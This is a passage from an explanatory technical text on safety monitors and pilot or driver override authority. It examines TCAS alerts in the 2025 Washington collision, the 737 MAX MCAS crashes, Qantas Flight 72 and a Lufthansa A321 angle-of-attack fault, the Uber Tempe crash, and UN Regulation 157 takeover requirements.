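The arrangement depends on the aircraft's radar altimeter. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* (2022) describes a command that TCAS issued at about 100 feet, apparently because of faulty altimeter data. The UK aviation regulator's guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, also says that TCAS may treat some aircraft below about 380 feet as being on the ground and not display them.

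The cockpit display shows the change with the label "TA ONLY" (traffic advisories only), and airline manuals list the heights. But Bramble reports that when investigators asked five pilots from PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the Washington collision, only one correctly identified the height that applied to an approach like that airliner's.

The pilots' ignorance matters because the same spoken warning means different things at different heights. A crew that hears "Traffic, traffic" at 5,000 feet should look outside and expect a command if the danger grows, but at 500 feet on approach, no command will follow. "Traffic, no commands available" would be more accurate there. Crews are not allowed to manoeuvre on the warning alone, so a pilot who cannot find the other aircraft has no instruction to act on, however close it comes.

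### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". The jet was 448 feet above the ground at the time, and TCAS would not have given the alert if the jet had been 50 feet lower.

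The captain was turning onto the final approach at night, and the first officer was checking that the approach was stable. They did not acknowledge the warning aloud, and they did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact. TCAS had worked as designed, but the NTSB concluded that without a command the crew did not know how serious the conflict was.

The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew carried tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but the pilots' helmets could not receive the sound, and crews rarely looked at the tablets while flying low on that route. The controller received a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked most of that instruction. Displaying TCAS commands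 in the tower would not have helped because TCAS did not issue any.

Investigators tested whether TCAS's successor, ACAS X, would have done better. In simulations described in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), the version for airliners gave its traffic warning eight seconds sooner. Lowering the cut-off for commands to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. This is plausible because the jet was still at 313 feet about a second before impact, so commands would have been available for almost the whole encounter. Fitting a developmental version to the helicopter reduced the risk by more than half, even when the jet kept its old TCAS and existing cut-off.

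The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to a helicopter route too close to the approach path and to a system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It listed the limitations of the warning systems as a contributing factor, so these results do not show that the cut-off was the main cause.

The board asked the FAA to evaluate lower cut-offs and, if they prove safe, to require them. The evaluation is necessary because a false command to climb would make a landing crew abandon its approach, possibly into the path of another aircraft. A reasonable compromise might be to block commands to descend near the ground but allow commands to climb at lower altitudes. TCAS already does this to a small extent, since it stops commanding descents at a slightly higher altitude than climbs.

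ACAS X should also produce fewer false alarms. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that the airliner version reduced alerts by 65% and improved safety by 20%. Its standards were complete in 2018, but the board's January 2026 report found that it was not in operation. Replacing TCAS with ACAS X would still not give a crew in the same position a command, because the current ACAS X standard keeps the same cut-off heights.

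## Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72: automatic protection acting on false sensor data

TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, but many airliners also have automatic functions that move the control surfaces. On the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A330, these functions followed their programmed rules but pushed the nose down on aircraft that were in no danger of stalling, because a sensor or a data unit was supplying false readings.

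Runtime assurance gives the monitor authority over the primary controller, but in these cases the pilots had better information than the automatic safeguard because they could see the horizon and compare several instruments. They needed to know that the safeguard was acting and to have a way to stop it.

The false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure it, but most airliners do not show it to the pilots.

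### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and at high angles of attack they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail that sets pitch trim. MCAS acted like a safety monitor in that it intervened when a sensor reading crossed a threshold, but Boeing meant it as a handling aid, so it was not strictly a safety monitor.

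NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS was available when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the reading from either one of the two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. In the accidents, a full movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
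3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilots used their own trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

Repeating the nose-down trim makes some sense if the reading is true, because the aircraft's nose is still too high. If the sensor is stuck at a false value, the trim cannot lower the reading, so the system keeps activating. When the pilots corrected the trim, they also started the five-second countdown to the next activation.

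Small shortfalls add up under this rule. If a pilot reverses only 80% of each nose-down movement, the uncorrected movement after five activations equals one full activation. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly countered the last few.

### What the crews saw

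The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but a different crew landed it safely. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor read higher than the right by | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
| Response to MCAS | Switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Countered it with the trim switches | Switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it back on |
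| Outcome | Landed | All 189 aboard died | All 157 aboard died |

On all three flights, the captain's control column began to shake around take-off, which warns of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's, and alerts announced both disagreements. On each flight, one bad sensor caused all of these symptoms, but none of them identified the sensor as the cause. They suggested that the aircraft was too slow or that its airspeed and altitude instruments had failed, not that there was a problem with the stabiliser.

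The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack vanes, but Boeing had not correctly enabled it, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, a report on the Indonesian investigation. Even with the alert, the pilots might not have understood what was happening. They did not know that MCAS existed, because their manuals and training left it out, so they had no reason to connect a faulty vane with a moving stabiliser. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted by The Independent, concluded that this omission made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure.

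A large trim wheel in the cockpit turns with the stabiliser, which gave the crew one direct sign of its movement. But the wheel also turns during ordinary automatic trimming. A message such as "MCAS trimming nose down: left sensor high" would have shown the crew the action, its source and the reason for it.

### The controls that countered MCAS

The pilots had several ways to oppose MCAS, each with a drawback.

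| Control | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raises the nose with the elevators | The stabiliser stays where MCAS put it, so the pilot has to keep pulling |
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement | MCAS can start again after five seconds |
| Two cutout switches on the control stand | Stop MCAS for as long as they stay off | They also disable the pilots' electric trim |

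Only the cutout switches gave the crew a lasting override of the monitor. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the captain moved them to "cutout", then back to "normal", and the problem returned almost at once. He moved them to "cutout" again, and the crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. The override worked, but he had to experiment to find out what was wrong.

The Ethiopian crew also identified the switches, discussing them after the second MCAS activation. The flight data are consistent with the crew having moved them to "cutout" shortly afterwards. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level, and the switches had disabled the electric trim that could have relieved the force. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots, which suggests that they had restored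 power to the electric trim. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

The crew would have done best to trim the aircraft with the electric switches first and then cut power to the electric trim. That sequence is difficult to carry out while pulling hard on a shaking control column. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have removed the need for any sequence.

Information issued after the Lion Air accident did not prevent the second accident. In November 2018, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the repeated nose-down movements and told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The revision gave the right action, but the aircraft had not changed, and pilots still had to recognise the situation among the other alerts.

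### The reaction that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

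Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The simulation did not include the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so it also left out the shaking column and the disagreement alerts. In effect, Boeing tested whether pilots could handle an MCAS failure on its own, but in the accidents the sensor failure that triggered MCAS also caused these distractions.

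The runaway procedure also fits MCAS poorly. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches. It then waited five seconds before starting again, so each time it could look as if they had solved the problem.

Boeing relied on these assumptions to class an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A US inspector general's report, summarised in AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order Boeing 737 Max* (2020), found that Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor because the safety analysis had not rated the risks as catastrophic. Boeing therefore justified leaving out the sensor comparison that would have caught the bad data partly by assuming that pilots would handle a failure it had not told them about.

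The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test such assumptions with all the alerts that a failure would produce. This is probably the most transferable lesson of the two accidents, and it is easy to apply in a simulator. The NTSB also asked the FAA to set standards for systems that help crews find the most urgent action when many alerts sound at once.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second accident. The FAA (2020) cleared a redesigned version that differed from the original in three main ways.

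| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on one sensor | Compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much |
| Activated repeatedly while the reading stayed high | Activates once for each high-angle event |
| Could push the nose down further with each activation | Has limited authority, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column |

Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations, but two sensors could fail in the same way. The other two changes would then limit the system to one movement that the pilot could overpower.

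With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right, so it has to stop acting. The designers of Auto GCAS made the same choice when they ranked "do no harm" above avoiding a collision. This choice means that a single sensor failure disables the function. The crew needs to know when this happens, although losing a handling aid is much less urgent than a false activation.

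The FAA also required changes outside MCAS. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists rerouted stabiliser trim wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack system and a readiness flight for each aircraft. The redesign no longer depends on pilots reacting perfectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that airlines also had to start training pilots in a simulator to deal with MCAS failures.

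### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The Airbus A330 already had three sensors and compared them, but on 7 October 2008 an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched down twice in response to false data. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, explains how this happened.

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's sidestick sends a request to computers, which move the control surfaces. In their normal mode, called normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot does. If the angle of attack gets too high, they lower the nose.

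Three air data units supply the readings, each connected to its own vane. The computers did not simply use the middle value of the three, because two of the vanes sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore averaged the readings of units 1 and 2, and protected this average against bad data as follows:

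1. They compared all three readings 25 times a second.
2. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without comparing the readings or limiting how far it could jump.

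This worked for a single spike, a steady drift and a permanent fault, but step 4 had a gap. If one short spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine.

On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending false spikes on many kinds of data. The aircraft's true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but some of the spikes read 50.6 degrees. The average of the two is

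(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees,

far above the limit. The computers ordered the elevators to push the nose down by 10 degrees of elevator movement. Four came from the stall protection, and six came from a separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

In normal operation, the computers limit how fast the angle-of-attack value can change, so that a sudden error has little effect. Here the false value entered at the one step where the limit did not apply, and the limit then prolonged the error by slowing the value's return to normal.

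#### When the sidestick had no effect

The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but his input had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. Nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The second pitch-down came less than three minutes later and was milder, but this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

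Overriding the first pitch-down could not have prevented the injuries, because the pitch-down ended before anyone could have found a switch. An override would have been useful only in the two minutes before it, when the data were already wrong.

An ineffective control also creates a risk of overcorrection. A pilot who pulls and feels no response may pull much harder, and the whole input takes effect when the computers accept sidestick commands again. The ATSB noted this danger and found that the captain's input was the right size. A brief message that the protection was overriding the sidestick might help a less composed pilot, although few people would read it in two seconds. Pilots would be more likely to notice a sound or a vibration in the stick.

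#### A check that worked by accident

Each flight control computer has two channels that perform the same calculation and compare results. Both channels used the same rules for angle of attack, so both accepted the false spike. Their results differed only because they sampled the data at slightly different times, but that was enough to make the computers report faults and hand over their tasks to one another.

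Partway through the second pitch-down, these handovers moved the aircraft from normal law to alternate law, which has fewer protections. This switched off the stall protection, leaving only the six degrees from the other function. The check behind the handovers was designed to find faulty computers, but here it also weakened a false intervention caused by bad sensor data.

The change of control law also confused the crew. A message showed that the aircraft was in alternate law, but because the automatic trim had stopped working, they wrongly concluded that it was in direct law, which has no protections. In alternate law, the function that had supplied six of the ten degrees could still act at high speed. The crew were right to prepare for another pitch-down anyway.

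### Thirty-nine alerts in two minutes

Between the start of the false data and the first pitch-down, the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings, or about one alert every three seconds. Both the overspeed warnings and the stall warnings, which signal that the aircraft is close to losing lift, were false. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

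The crew could also make little sense of the screen that lists faults. It sorted messages by severity and then put the newest on top, which works well for most failures. But here the same messages kept recurring, so the list kept scrolling and the crew could not work through it. They also could not silence the alerts, which continued until landing about 50 minutes later.

Unit 1 has two halves, one for air data and one for the aircraft's attitude and position. It correctly reported a fault in the second half and marked nearly all of that data as invalid. It did not detect the spikes in its air data, so it sent them to the flight control computers as valid. Only switching off the air data half of unit 1 would have prevented the first pitch-down, but the message calling for this did not appear until 33 minutes after the fault began.

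The ATSB concluded that better fault detection in the unit mattered more than a redesign of the message screen. This is convincing, because re-sorting the list could not have displayed a message that did not exist. But the flight control computers had better information than the unit did, because they constantly compared all three sources. Each new spike in unit 1's angle of attack data was evidence that the unit was faulty, and counting those spikes would have revealed the fault well within two minutes.

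Airbus later added something close to this. The new software drops the 1.2-second rule, checks each angle-of-attack reading for repeated jumps, and rejects a unit that produces them for the rest of the flight. It also suppresses false stall warnings from a rejected unit. Under the old design, the computers could reject a unit without telling the pilots. This spared the pilots an alert but left them unaware that the protection had lost one of its three sources of angle-of-attack data.

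### Switching off a protection through its data

On the A330 and its smaller relatives, which have no button for turning off stall protection, pilots can override the protection monitor by switching off the air data units that supply its data. The computers then have too few independent readings to compare, so they change to alternate law, in which stall protection is unavailable.

A Lufthansa flight on 5 November 2014 shows how hard this is to work out in the air. An Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at readings of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, which were normal at the time. But the limit at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft flies faster, and when it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, the frozen readings appeared dangerously high. The account and times below come from the investigators' interim report (BFU, 2015).

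| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the protection pushes the nose down |
| 08:04:54 | The computers reject unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack |
| 08:11 | The aircraft automatically sends all three readings to the airline's technicians |
| 08:36 | The crew switches off unit 3, with no effect |
| 08:52 | The technicians suggest that vanes 1 and 2 may be frozen |
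| 08:59 | The crew switches off unit 2, and the protection stops |

The aircraft reached a descent rate of about 4,000 feet per minute even though the co-pilot was pulling back on the sidestick. The captain took over, pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled off 4,000 feet below where the problem began. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no applicable procedure in their handbook.

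On Flight 72, the automatic protection acted on bad data from one source even though the other two were good, while on the Lufthansa flight two bad sources outvoted a good one. The fault message also identified the third vane, which was working, as faulty, so the crew's first attempt at an override switched off the only correct reading. The data that would have revealed the problem were available in a cockpit menu and had reached the ground 41 minutes before the technicians suggested the solution. Displaying the three readings side by side would have let the pilots see that two were frozen.

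The danger was not entirely new. Earlier in 2014, EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014), a directive from the European regulator, had warned that blocked vanes could cause a pitch-down that pilots might be unable to counter even with the stick fully back. After the Lufthansa flight, Airbus and the regulators issued an emergency procedure for more models. The version for the A330 and A340, which the FAA published in the Federal Register (2015), tells the crew to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two in either of these situations:

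- In steady, wings-level flight, the strip on the speed scale that marks the protection's limit permanently covers the strip that marks the lowest selectable speed.
- The aircraft keeps pitching down at a safe speed, and pulling back does not stop it.

The procedure is clever because switching off any two units removes the protection, so the crew doesn't have to work out which one is wrong. In the second situation, the pilots must act immediately.

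The override is still hard to use under stress. The pilot has to decide that the nose-down push is false, even though the same push could save the aircraft in a real emergency. The switches are on the overhead panel, away from the controls the pilot is fighting, and their labels refer to data sources rather than stall protection. The override also disables other protections along with the faulty function, and the directive cautions that false stall warnings and a misleading speed display can follow. In a dive, delay makes the problem worse because rising speed lowers the protection's limit and sustains the nose-down command.

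Four crews who needed to switch off an air data unit took very different times to do it.

| Flight | What prompted the crew | Time until the right unit was off |
|---|---|---|
| A330, September 2006 | A fault light that came on intermittently | 30 minutes |
| Qantas Flight 72, October 2008 | No usable message or procedure | Not switched off in flight |
| A330, December 2008 | A new procedure tied to a specific fault message | 28 seconds |
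| A321, November 2014 | Advice from technicians on the ground | 55 minutes |

The December 2008 crew had the same type of failure as Flight 72, but by then Airbus had told pilots to switch off the air data half of the unit whenever the inertial half reported a fault. Doing this within 28 seconds would have prevented both of Flight 72's pitch-downs. An indirect override can therefore work if pilots have one clear cue and one short action to take in response. Providing these requires someone to foresee the failure, which nobody had done before Flight 72.

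A single switch that turns off the protections would be easier to find, and pilots could use it for failures that no one had anticipated. It would also be easier to misuse in a real stall. Requiring two deliberate movements, such as lifting a cover and pressing a button, would reduce that risk without making the pilot reason about data sources.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot overpower

Designers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to override a protection. A pilot who persists can exceed a soft limit, which only resists or warns, but cannot exceed a hard limit, however hard they pull. Airbus aircraft in normal law have hard limits on angle of attack. The redesigned MCAS is closer to a soft limit.

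The best argument for hard limits is that the pilot may be wrong. In July 2012, an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing, and its high-angle-of-attack protection triggered. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records no injuries or damage. A crew in that situation has no reason to override the protection, but a startled pilot who pulls back hard can stall an aircraft without hard limits. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the A330's airspeed probes, the computers switched to alternate law, which lacks the normal stall protection, and the crew held the nose up until the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

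Hard limits also let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance without fear. A pilot trying to clear a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers hold the best safe angle. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that angle by feel. False activations are also rare. According to the ATSB, Flight 72 was the only case in over 28 million flight hours in which incorrect data from an air data unit moved the elevators of an A330 or A340.

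The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every way data will go wrong, so someone with independent evidence should have the last word. The same flight supports this argument, because Airbus's peer review, safety assessment, simulation and testing of its flight control system had all missed the 1.2-second gap. The strongest evidence for soft limits is the regulators' warning. If a false protection can hold the nose down even when the pilot pulls the stick fully back, a crew that doesn't know about the air data switches could lose an aircraft whose only fault is two frozen vanes.

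US certification rules similarly require that pilots be able to initially counter a failed automatic system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching it off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

MCAS complicates the argument, because pilots could in principle overpower it at any moment, yet 346 people died in the two 737 MAX crashes. The hard limits on Flight 72 and the Lufthansa flight killed nobody. Too few accidents exist to compare the two approaches statistically, but these cases suggest that whether a system is labelled a hard limit or overridable matters less than how much harm a false activation can do before the crew stops it. On Flight 72, each push lasted about two or three seconds, at 37,000 feet. MCAS pushed for up to ten seconds at a time, soon after take-off. The pilots had very little authority over it because their override expired after five seconds,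 and MCAS could keep pushing until they used the cutout switches.

A less obvious risk of hard limits is that a pilot who trusts one may fly right up to it, much as some F-16 pilots might with the chevrons, and have no margin if it fails to act. In November 2008, an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan had two frozen angle-of-attack vanes because water from a rinse three days earlier had entered the sensors, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) explains that the damaged system made the aircraft behave differently from what its crew would expect in normal law, and that it stalled too low to recover.

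A reasonable compromise would keep the protection hard while all the sensors agree and make it soft if any of them disagrees for more than a moment. The crew would then get a message that identifies the conflicting readings. Under this design, the pilot on the Lufthansa flight could have overpowered the false push by pulling, since the third vane still disagreed with the two frozen ones. The drawback is that one broken vane would weaken the protection for the rest of the flight, and a crew could stall the aircraft during that time. With a clear message and a strong resisting force on the stick, that seems a smaller risk than a hard limit that follows whichever sensors are in the majority.

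## Automated cars: test drivers, transition demands and remote assistance

The crews of the 737 MAX flights and Qantas Flight 72 were alert and at the controls when an automatic function pushed the nose down. People who supervise automated cars have often had nothing to do for a long time before they must act, and they may then have only seconds to respond. A test driver has to watch experimental software and take over when it makes a mistake. The driver of a production car with approved automation may look away from the road until the car issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over. Remote staff respond to requests for assistance from driverless cars, which usually still control their own steering and brakes.

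### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was behind the wheel. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Test driver |
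|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Keeps changing the classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
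| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who did.

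Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the driver could take over. But the software did not alert her when the second began, even though Uber was relying on her to handle an emergency she had not noticed.

The braking rules made this worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder braking, or a faster build-up of braking, than the software was allowed to use. If the hazard had not eased by the end of the suppressed second, the software still could not prevent the crash. Its rules also did not let it brake hard just to reduce the impact speed, so the driver was the only protection in most real emergencies.

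Removing the suppression alone would not have helped much. The software limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², but the car was 1.2 seconds from the pedestrian. By a rough calculation, braking at once under that limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit four times higher, as Uber later set it, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

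### What the test driver lacked

The driver had enough authority. She could take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob, and she had done so 19 minutes before the crash, three seconds after an alert. Just before the crash, she lacked information, partly because she wasn't looking at the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

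An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash without any signal from the car. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian 243 feet ahead under street lights. NTSB calculated that a driver who began full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious, because the car needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, so a driver would have had closer to 2.7 seconds to begin braking.

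For a driver who was looking down, several signals or safeguards could have made a difference.

| Seconds before impact | What was missing | What it could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 to 2.5 | A sound when the software could not settle on what a nearby object was | Two seconds or more to look up and brake, at the cost of many nuisance alerts |
| 2.5 | The Volvo's own collision warning | About 1.3 seconds in which to begin full braking and still stop |
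| 1.4 | The Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Probably no collision, or one at low speed |
| 1.2 | An alert that the software had found an emergency and was not braking | A slower impact at best, because the car could barely have stopped even with instant full braking |

The earliest signal would have been the most useful, but it would also have sounded most often, and drivers would have learned to ignore it. A better design would have slowed the car whenever the software could not classify an object near the car's path, which would have allowed more time without involving the driver.

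Uber's tablet display did little to help with supervision. While the car was moving, the tablet showed its progress along the route, and the driver used the tablet to record unusual events. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person in the passenger seat had recorded them. Uber then gave that job to the driver too, who had to look away from the road to do it.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. It also cited research showing that people get worse at spotting a system's failures as the failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the eleven months up to February 2018, the recordings they did check showed 18 drivers breaking the phone rule.

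### The emergency braking that Uber's software switched off

The Volvo had a factory-installed safety monitor that could warn of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians. It switched off when Uber's software took control of the car.

This is the reverse of runtime assurance, because engaging the least trusted controller removed the monitor. The companies did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

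Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

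Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking would take priority and when. It had also removed the one-second suppression, let the software brake to make a crash less severe, and put a second person back in the car. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

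Uber reported that dropping the suppression had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the software could have done without the suppression at 45 mph.

### How long a takeover takes

A driver who gets an alert has to look up, work out what is happening, decide what to do and act. The test driver's three-second takeover earlier in the trip followed a routine alert that the software was disengaging. In an emergency, the driver also has to carry out the right manoeuvre, and the time at which they touch the wheel does not show whether they have understood the situation.

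The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose half of all drivers take over within three seconds and the slower times form a long tail, as reaction times usually do. The illustrative figures below assume a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5.

| Time allowed | Drivers not yet in control |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 50% |
| 5 s | 15% |
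| 7 s | 5% |
| 10 s | 1% |

Under these assumptions, half the drivers would not have enough time to take over if the designer allowed only the median time. Even with ten seconds, one driver in a hundred would not have enough, so the car needs to be able to respond safely on its own when nobody takes over.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is built around such a response. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

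Unlike Uber's test driver, the driver of such a car does not have to watch the road but must stay available. The car checks for at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it does not find them, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over.

#### The signals

| Situation | What the driver must receive |
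|---|---|
| System active | A constant symbol, such as a steering wheel marked "AUTO", and a second indication visible from the corner of the eye |
| Driver tries to switch on a system that is unavailable | A visual message |
| Failure that affects required functions | At least a visual signal |
| Request to take over | A visual signal with a sound or vibration, which becomes stronger within 4 s |
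| Automatic stop after no response | A more urgent visual signal with a sound or vibration |
| Emergency manoeuvre | A visual signal |
| System switches off | The "active" symbol disappears, usually with a sound |

This is far more than the aviation standard F3269-21 requires. The sound at switch-off is particularly useful, because a driver can easily fail to notice that a symbol has disappeared.

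A transition demand is the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over. The demand must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and the car must stop showing films or other entertainment on its built-in screens. Stopping the built-in screens would not have interrupted the Tempe driver, who was watching her own phone.

#### Ten seconds, then a stop

During a transition demand, the car keeps driving. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place to stop. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

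The system switches off at the end of the stop. The car then stays where it is until someone drives it away manually, and the driver cannot use the automation again until the next engine start.

If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre before the exit.

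The car cannot give that much notice of an obstacle it has only just detected. A system approved for 130 km/h must have a detection range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, the minimum range of 46 metres gives 2.8 seconds. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding the obstacle, and the ten seconds' notice applies only when the car can keep driving safely while it waits.

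It requires the car to start an emergency manoeuvre when avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more. The car must do this even if it can only make the crash less severe, and must use its full braking power if necessary. Uber's software, by contrast, suppressed the car's brakes at a similar threshold.

#### What counts as an override

| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers with enough force for long enough | Overrides the steering and switches the system off |
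| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides its speed control and triggers a transition demand, or switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerates | May override the speed control, with the same consequences |
| Uses the turn signal | Triggers a transition demand |
| Presses the off switch | Switches the system off, provided the driver has control of the steering |
| Takes the wheel during a transition demand | Switches the system off, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive |

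The force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. These conditions all guard against a driver accidentally knocking a control and leaving nobody steering the car.

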